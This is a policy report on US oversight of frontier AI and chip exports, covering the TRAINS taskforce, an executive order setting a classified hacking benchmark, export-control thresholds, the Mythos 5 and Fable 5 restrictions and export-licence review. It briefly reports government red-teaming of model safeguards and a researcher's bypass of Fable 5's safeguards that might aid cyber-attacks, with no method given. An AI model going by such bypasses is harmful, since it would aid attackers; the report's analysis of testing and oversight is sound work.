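The US government's main attempt to bring these experts together is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI has chaired since it launched in November 2024. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department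 of Homeland Security with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Members lend experts and facilities, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. By May 2026 the taskforce drew on more than ten agencies.

The national laboratories have scientists and secure buildings that CAISI lacks. In a 2024 agreement with the Commerce Department, the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) described its seventeen laboratories and its ability to test AI for national security threats. The agreement also covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The correct answers to nuclear questions may be secret, in which case a tester without a security clearance could not write or mark the test. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) announced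 that December that it had joined the testing effort as one of ten laboratories.

CAISI handles much of the contact with companies. NIST (2026) told an advisory committee in March that its agreements with developers waive the usual terms of service so that staff can try to break a model's safeguards. The taskforce then passes its findings to national security agencies for their own use. NIST describes the taskforce's members and aims but does not say how many assessments have been finished, so it is hard to tell how much of this cooperation happens in practice.

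There were signs of rivalry among federal agencies by the spring of 2026. In April the NSA and CAISI could use Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview but CISA could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). A month later, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models.

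### Executive Order 14409

President Trump largely settled that dispute in the NSA's favour on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can hack. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

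| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| How to build the benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House advisers, and Commerce through the director of NIST |
| Which models count as covered | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, director of CISA, other defence officials |
| Whether to hand over a covered model | The developer | Nobody |
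| Which trusted partners get it early | The developer and the government together | Nobody named |

A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". These organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Both measures are meant to give defenders a head start and so reduce the harm a capable model can do.

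The order forbids officials to treat any of this as authority for compulsory licensing. But a company cannot opt out of the assessment, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute noted in Breaking Defense (2026). The NSA can label a model using a test that the developer can neither see nor contest, and the developer can choose only whether to provide access. Refusing may also feel risky because the Commerce Department has other powers, which it used that same month to restrict exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

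Nguyen considers the definition of a covered model the hardest part. A model that looks unremarkable on its own can become a powerful hacking tool inside a larger automated system, so he wants officials to judge whole systems. Dangerous models will escape review if the definition is too narrow, while too broad a definition will overload the few people able to do the reviews. The order leaves the term undefined, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the roles and resources for building the benchmark are unclear. The agencies have to pay for the benchmark from existing budgets.

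The order's benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered model for that reason, so CAISI and the taskforce would have to examine it under CAISI's voluntary agreements.

### The case for and against a secret standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes, and it proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

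The objection is slightly overstated, because the Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark and NIST advises on it. But the director need only consult other officials before making a determination, and NIST is not one of them. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, and it may want to use the hacking abilities it must assess. Even a disinterested agency can misjudge a model because of a badly configured tool or a broken task, and outsiders can't find such errors in a test they have never seen.

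Secrecy still has practical advantages. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train models on them, and foreign hackers could learn what American officials know how to detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

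Supporters also say the arrangement is fast. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He prefers a flexible structure in which companies and officials exchange information and respond quickly to problems. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would hold back American companies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that 30 days is enough. Testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and repairs then take more time. An agency might finish a first assessment in a month if its tests and staff were already in place, but it could not if it had to recruit a biologist or rebuild a test environment.

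The reasons for keeping test questions secret do not apply to the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government uses some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can later review. Export controls are a closer comparison. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that officials publish the technical limits for controlled hardware, and suggests a similar public threshold for AI models alongside classified tests. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without learning what the tests contain.

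### What is public about the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not released the framework or the testing metrics. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Semafor reported that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic.

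The White House told major developers in early August that the programme would not cover open-weight models, the only known exclusion. Officials can download and test such a model after its release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by then nobody can recall it. Ferren notes that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems, so the exclusion could leave a serious gap.

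It is less clear how much testing has taken place. In late August, Defense One found nothing in Kosiba's remarks to show that the programme was fully running or that companies had begun to supply models. By early September, federal agencies were being sued over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because its testers' access was reportedly interrupted in September. CAISI's findings may also become harder to see. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its frontier model test results.

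## How technical limits in export rules are written

The American government wants to stop China's military from getting the computing power to train advanced AI, but that aim doesn't tell an exporter which chips need a licence. The exporter needs a numerical limit that anyone can check against a chip's specifications, and a list of the destinations and customers for which chips above that limit need a licence. Rule writers therefore choose a measurable property, set a limit, define the terms so that different companies get the same answer, and decide whom the rule covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written such limits for chips since 2022 and for rented computing since November 2026. It also wrote one for AI models but never enforced it.

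### Two measures of a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of a chip's calculations with the length of the numbers it uses. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate that counts as two operations. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words. In symbols it is

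TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and b is the length of the operation in bits.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 989.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. The chip does half as many multiply-accumulates with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because the bit length doubles. If the formula left out the bit length, a manufacturer could halve a chip's score by quoting the 16-bit speed.

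The H100's TPP is far above the limit of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. The H20, which Nvidia later made for Chinese customers, does about 148 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8, or 2,368, about half the limit.

The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right speed to use takes some knowledge of chips. The H100 speed in Nvidia's brochure is twice the speed that counts under BIS's definition, because the brochure figure applies only when half of certain numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. A generalist who used the brochure figure would double the TPP, so a chip with a true score of 3,000 would wrongly appear to need a licence.

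The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only the parts made with modern transistors. The H100 covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses the two measures together to sort data-centre chips.

| TPP | Performance density | What the 2023 rule required for China |
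|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Advance notice gives BIS and other agencies 25 days to object to an export. Nvidia's H20 chip did not require even this notice, because its TPP was just below 2,400 and its performance density, about 2.9, was below 3.2. But in April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, partly because of the chip's fast memory, which neither TPP nor performance density measures.

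### How chipmakers got around the 2022 limits

BIS's first rule on AI chips, from October 2022, required a licence only when a chip met two conditions. It had to score at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was sensible because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips have to keep sharing their results.

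Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds for requiring a licence, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same processing speed but a slower link of 400 gigabytes per second. It modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS later acknowledged that chips it had not restricted could train AI models nearly as well as those it had.

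A chip engineer might have foreseen that manufacturers would meet the export limits by slowing the links between chips rather than the chips' processing. A manufacturer can slow the links on a finished design cheaply, and developers can partly compensate by arranging training so that the chips exchange less data. Processing speed is much harder to give up because customers are paying for it.

The 2023 revision dropped the link test, and Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes performance density as its replacement. The drafters tried to anticipate the next workaround, in which a buyer replaces each restricted chip with several smaller ones. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 6,400 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a performance density of 8. If its maker cuts the design into four, each piece has a TPP of only 1,600 but the same density, so it still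 needs a licence.

The maker could lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but that makes each chip more expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would have to cover about 811 square millimetres to stay below 5.92, and factories can't make a single piece of silicon much bigger than that. Cutting the hypothetical chip into five would avoid the limits, because each piece would have a TPP of 1,280, below the floor of 1,600. The floor therefore makes sense only if linking so many small chips is impractical. Engineers have to judge whether it is, and revisit that judgement as methods of joining chips improve.

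### Defining the terms

The 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining the word, and the industry had no standard definition, so two companies could score the same chip differently. One company told BIS that only a small group of experts in both semiconductors and export law could fully understand the rule. Another said BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule shortly after its publication.

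The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected the first complaint but agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practical manual for the old formula, but instead worked with a technical advisory committee on a new one. It also had to decide which products the rule should cover. Routers and DNA sequencing machines may contain chips fast enough to exceed the limit, but BIS did not mean to control either product. Chips for gaming computers raised a similar problem, so BIS exempted those below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres.

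BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, but only after publishing it. BIS argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That is a good reason, but it means the public cannot find loopholes before a rule is published. BIS did consult its advisory committees before issuing the 2022 rule, and the loophole still got through. BIS therefore needs its own engineers to look for loopholes in drafts as Nvidia's designers would.

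### The limit that now applies to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules of January and November 2026 still use the chip category it defined in 2023, but add further numbers. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, and it often determines how fast a model can produce text. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

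The rule names two products that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so the drafters probably started with the products they wanted to allow and set the TPP limit just above them. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, is well over the limit. Politicians made the decision to allow H200 sales to China, and after that, setting the TPP limit took little engineering knowledge. The drafters needed more of it to see that TPP alone would be a poor test and that the rule also needed a limit on memory.

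An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter says. The exporter must explain any change in a chip model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a faster chip under an approved name.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

In the mid-2020s, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy an H100 but could apparently rent time on one in Malaysia. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that a company selling computing power is not exporting anything, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives only the results, not hardware, software or technology.

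BIS released a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule depends on BIS's technical definitions, although officials outside BIS wrote it.

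An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

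The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. According to the National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips have not been exported.

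### Technical questions in the remote-access rule

Calculating a customer's TPP is harder than counting the chips in one building because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites, neither site reaches 8 million TPP, but together they provide nearly 16 million. Most large cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so an engineer has to judge whether two sites operate as a unified whole.

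A limit in TPP also does not account for how long a customer uses the chips, because TPP measures speed. A company that rents 800 H100s for a day goes over the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it despite getting about 320 times as much computing. A limit on total calculations would avoid this, but the data centre would have to meter every customer, and an exporter could not know the total when it shipped the chips.

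According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A Singaporean firm might rent the chips, train a model and send it to a client in Shanghai. An engineer at the data centre may be able to tell from the pattern of use that the firm is training a model, but not who the client is.

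An exemption covers recommender systems, the software that shops and social media sites use to choose what to show each person. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that it excludes systems that include generative models. This distinction may be hard to apply, since a shop can use a language model to interpret a search and an older kind of program to rank the products. Someone who understands both has to decide whether the whole system qualifies.

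Lawyers can handle much of the rest. Exporters must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them, and if the data centre refuses to provide them, the exporter is presumed to have known of the forbidden use. A generalist with a good form could collect these records. The largest legal dispute is over whether BIS's 2023 rule, which restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, already covered rented computing. BIS now maintains that it did, so companies may have broken the law for three years without realising it. Morrison Foerster considers such claims contestable, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

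### The limit on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted the export of weights, among other things. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the rule applied if the developer kept the weights private and used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS expected to approve applications for 18 friendly destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and to deny most others. The rule also reached some models that foreign companies trained on American chips.

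An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that peak, a developer needs about 2.9 million chip-days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months. Reaching the limit was therefore well beyond a university or a small company.

A developer can use its own records to check whether a model exceeds a limit on training computation before anyone tests the model. But the government cares about what the model can do, and the amount of computation is an imperfect measure of that. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, reproducing some of its abilities with a fraction of the operations. AI engineers have to decide whether the computation used to produce those answers counts toward the limit, and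 how often to update the limit.

In May 2025, the month most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which companies and allied governments had opposed. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the remote-access rule formally removed it, along with the control on weights.

### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

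The government had gone more than a year without enforcing a limit on models when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, and a smaller group could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted.

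On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without publishing a rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

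Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyber-attacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and also affected models that had been on the market for months. Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. Another report, from a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

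Specialists could have tested Anthropic's reply by repeating the method on Fable 5 and on older models, then comparing the results. If the older models gave the same help, blocking the new ones would have achieved little. CAISI may have done this in the tests it apparently ran just before the order, but the government published no results. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, then CAISI's head, received a briefing on the model's abilities. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the White House first responded.

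The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, apparently had less influence. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

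The restrictions lasted 18 days, and access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The partners included American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review.

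The letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, such as China or Russia. Mondaq finds no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners, wherever they are, or for treating access to a model as an export. The letter also conflicted with BIS's published advice on cloud services. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

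The letter restricted two products by name and set no technical limit, so other developers could not tell whether their own models might be restricted next. Mondaq suggests that once the government has identified the abilities that worry it, BIS could publish them in a category it keeps for newly controlled items. AI engineers would then have to design a test for those abilities and set a cutoff score, which would raise the same problems of elicitation and scoring as any capability evaluation. Hoefer warns that if the government continues to act by private letter, the letters will gradually begin to function as a rule that nobody has debated.

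### Which steps need engineers

| Step | Who has to do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to measure | Chip or AI engineers | Performance density in place of link speed |
| Set the number | Engineers, once politicians have chosen the aim | The floor of 1,600 for small chips |
| Define the terms | Engineers and lawyers together | What counts as an operation, or as linked data centres |
| Establish legal authority | Lawyers | Whether renting out a chip is an export |
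| Identify restricted customers | Lawyers | Companies with a Chinese ultimate parent |
| Choose countries and work with allies | Diplomats | Licences for Malaysia and Brazil |

The lawyers' steps are also demanding. The 2022 rule accidentally put a second control on technology for certain computers, so companies needed permission to send it to any country except Canada. BIS corrected the mistake in 2023. A careful export lawyer could have found it without knowing how the computers worked.

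Diplomats have to judge what other governments will accept. In 2023 BIS extended its chip licensing to more than 40 countries and tightened its rules on chip-making machines, apparently to match the rules of Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies sell similar machines. Under the November 2026 rule, the commerce secretary can add to the five countries with a high risk of diversion after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The same rule limits which foreign chip designers can qualify for easier treatment. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify unless BIS has already approved them, which a diplomat would be more likely to notice than an engineer.

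Lawyers and diplomats can publish a rule without engineers, but its flaws may not show at first. The mistake in the 2022 limits became obvious only when Nvidia began selling chips that fell just outside them. BIS's correction took effect in November 2023, 13 months after the original rule.

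## How export licence applications are reviewed

Suppose an American supplier wants to sell 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. It needs a licence, and since January 2026 BIS has considered such sales case by case. The application goes through BIS and up to three other departments, and a serious dispute can take it to the president. Most of the work is clerical or legal, but a few steps require someone who understands the chips.

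### Filing the application

In the application, the supplier describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use. For AI chips going to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asks for each chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and peak power use. The supplier must certify that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of its shipments to American customers. It must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other countries, and explain how the buyer will screen its own customers and secure the building.

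A clerk can tell whether the application is complete, and an accountant can check the sales figures. The supplier must also certify that the order will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers. To check this, an official has to know what else the factory could make on the same production lines.

BIS expected its January policy to add about 100 licence applications a year to the roughly 30,000 it handles. A few people who know AI chips well could review all the additional applications, but clerks could not.

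### The first nine days

*Part 750*, the section of the export regulations on processing applications, gives BIS nine days for a first review. In that time, a licensing officer checks how the exporter has classified the item, then approves the application, announces an intention to deny it, returns it or refers it to other departments.

The officer classifies an item by matching it to an entry on the control list, which helps determine whether it needs a licence and how strict the review will be. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so its total processing performance (TPP) is also 15,832, well below the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. Anyone can compare those two numbers, but an engineer is more likely to ask whether the stated TPP describes the product as the buyer will use it. A supplier might have slowed a faster chip with software that the buyer could remove.

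BIS hires engineers for this work. It advertised a licensing post covering lasers and sensors for someone with an engineering degree or equivalent training who could get a top-secret clearance. The engineer checks measurements such as power output against the figures in the application. BIS also advertised on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, for a general engineer to process applications, write technical analyses and represent BIS at meetings with other departments. In these posts, engineers also do much of the administration, so BIS could free some of their time for engineering by giving the administration to someone else.

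Exporters who are unsure how to classify a product can ask BIS before they apply. The regulations give BIS 14 days to answer, but its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* gives an average of 201 days for the 3,700 requests the agency completed that year. The report does not explain the delay. Generalists could probably have helped only with the simplest products.

Officers also screen the buyer against watch lists and establish who owns the company. This work is mostly procedural, but ownership can matter more than the chip's specifications. Under the January rule, for example, BIS would presume denial if the same Shanghai company wanted its H200s for a data centre in Malaysia.

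When a buyer looks doubtful, BIS can gather intelligence on it. Its analysts supplied such information for 629 applications in fiscal 2023, fewer than 2 per cent of the total. Officials can also visit the buyer before deciding, but BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* records only 54 of these pre-licence checks worldwide. An engineer can help by judging whether the order fits the buyer's stated use. If a small company says it needs 2,000 H200 chips to run a customer-service chatbot, an engineer who knows how much computing a chatbot needs would suspect another purpose.

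### Review by Defense, Energy and State

BIS sends the application to the other departments at the same time. BIS controls AI chips for reasons of regional stability, which mainly concern Defense and State, while Energy concentrates on nuclear risks. Each department has 10 days to point out missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law.

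If a department misses the 30-day deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. If the Defense Department is short of engineers, an application may therefore go ahead without anyone there having examined it properly, rather than being delayed.

If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees. The time limits add up to 90 days, by which point BIS must have resolved the application or referred it to the president.

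| Stage | Who decides or advises | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS licensing officer | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy and State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints | 14, plus 5 to appeal | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11, plus 5 to appeal | 74 |
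| Export Administration Review Board | The secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 11, plus 5 to appeal to the president | 90 |

The Operating Committee reviewed 614 licence cases in fiscal 2023, and 45 of them went on to the assistant secretaries. Senior officials are unlikely to know much about chip design, so they depend on the technical analysis that engineers wrote at the start of the review.

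An application can lawfully take longer than 90 days because BIS does not count some periods towards that limit. For example, it excludes time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions or for a foreign government to give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. It also excludes the time taken by most pre-licence checks.

### Licence conditions

BIS can approve a sale on conditions, such as a ban on passing the chips to another company. A lawyer can write that condition. But if officials want to keep the buyer from training very large models, an engineer has to turn that aim into a condition they can check, perhaps a limit on how many chips the buyer may connect.

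BIS sometimes removes licence conditions that departments have agreed on. Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions approved by the Operating Committee from seven licences. The officials found out only when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new applications. BIS said it had removed conditions from five, because the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or concerned goods and uses outside the application. It said it had imposed conditions on the other two.

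BIS may have been right that some of the wording was redundant, but a condition that looks irrelevant to a lawyer may close a technical loophole. BIS could have checked by asking the department that proposed the condition.

### What the 2025 audit found

GAO's auditors studied the licensing system from February 2024 to June 2025. They analysed BIS's funding and staffing since fiscal 2013, along with 15 measures of its work, and interviewed officials at all four departments. They compared BIS's planning with the government's guide to workforce planning, and its information sharing with federal standards for internal control. They did not re-examine a sample of decided applications, so they identified weaknesses in the process but could not estimate how many decisions were wrong.

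Between 2013 and 2023, the number of applications the licensing office processed rose by 53 per cent, from 24,782 to 37,943, while its positions increased only from 217 to 218. Applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174.

These figures probably exaggerate the growth in technical work. About 6,100 of the 2023 applications were for firearms and related items, which BIS took over from the State Department in 2020. Those applications account for nearly half the increase. Another 12,328 were for military items that had also moved from State, mostly aircraft parts and electronics. Requests to classify products fell by a third over the decade, while annual additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465.

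GAO's main criticism was that BIS counts its tasks but does not measure how long they take or how many people they need. A rifle shipment to Canada and a large sale of AI chips to China each count as one application. BIS therefore cannot tell from its own figures how many more chip engineers or clerks it needs.

The government's guide recommends a workforce plan covering two or three years, but BIS had none and estimated its staffing needs each year when it requested funding. Its officials told GAO that unstable funding discouraged them from planning further ahead. In a March 2024 assessment, BIS concluded that it needed more technical experts and enforcement staff, but it did not give GAO the model behind its numbers.

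The audit also found that reviewers at other departments could not easily see everything BIS knew about a buyer. BIS processes applications on an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified one. It keeps its background reports about foreign buyers on a separate classified site, which only a few people at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials said they did not always know that a report existed.

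Some reviewers recommended denial because the resulting dispute would force BIS to share more information. An application could therefore go to a committee even though nobody really objected to it.

BIS could fix many of these problems without hiring chip engineers. It told GAO that it would help to have a single classified portal open to all reviewers and automatic transfers between the two main systems. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's four recommendations, which were to write a long-term workforce plan, share all relevant information, consult other departments before changing licence conditions, and agree on new guidance for writing those conditions.

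### How long reviews take

The average waiting time depends heavily on which applications it covers. BIS's annual reports cover applications for all kinds of goods, from rifles to supercomputers. The South China Morning Post quotes separate figures for China from Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story on TTNews from spring 2026, uses data that the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses its own survey of technology exporters from early 2026.

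| Period | Applications or firms covered | Waiting time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | All applications | About 40 days on average | South China Morning Post |
| Fiscal 2022 | Applications involving China | About 77 days on average | South China Morning Post |
| Fiscal 2023 | All 37,943 processed | 38 days on average | BIS |
| Calendar 2024 | All applications | 60 days on average | BIS |
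| Calendar 2025 | All, about 30,500 | 62 days on average | BIS |
| First half of 2025 | Chip companies' exports to allies | 76 days on average | TTNews |
| January to March 2026 | 31 firms, about two-thirds in the chip industry | 56% reported averages above 180 days | CSIS |

The average review time had already reached 60 days in 2024, so the staff losses and closer political control of 2025 cannot explain most of the increase since 2023. Critics usually compare 2025 with 2023, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also asked whether the dispute committees still met regularly.

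Comparing the 76-day figure with the 38 days for all goods may also exaggerate the slowdown. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips going to allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist. Those applications may be harder to review than average.

The CSIS survey suggests much longer delays, but it covers only 31 firms, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Trade associations distributed the survey, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Each firm also counted once, however many applications it had, so the survey does not show that 56 per cent of applications took more than 180 days.

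Some respondents complained that BIS had too few staff who understood semiconductors and that applications waited a long time before anyone was assigned to them. Others said applications to export to China seemed to stall at the final stage until BIS's leaders gave guidance. More engineers might help with the first two problems but not with the third.

Many applications could have missed the 90-day limit even though the average, as BIS points out, is well below it at 62 days. If BIS finished 80 per cent of applications in 30 days and the rest in 190, the average would be 62 days, but one application in five would have taken more than twice the limit.

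### How many applications are waiting

BIS's annual reports do not say how many applications are pending, but a standard result about queues, Little's law, gives an estimate:

pending applications = applications finished per day × average days each one takes

In fiscal 2023 BIS finished about 38,000 applications, or 104 a day. If each took 38 days, about 4,000 were pending at any time. In 2025 it finished about 30,500, or 84 a day. If each took 62 days, about 5,200 were pending. By this estimate, the queue grew by roughly 30 per cent while the number of applications BIS finished fell by about a fifth.

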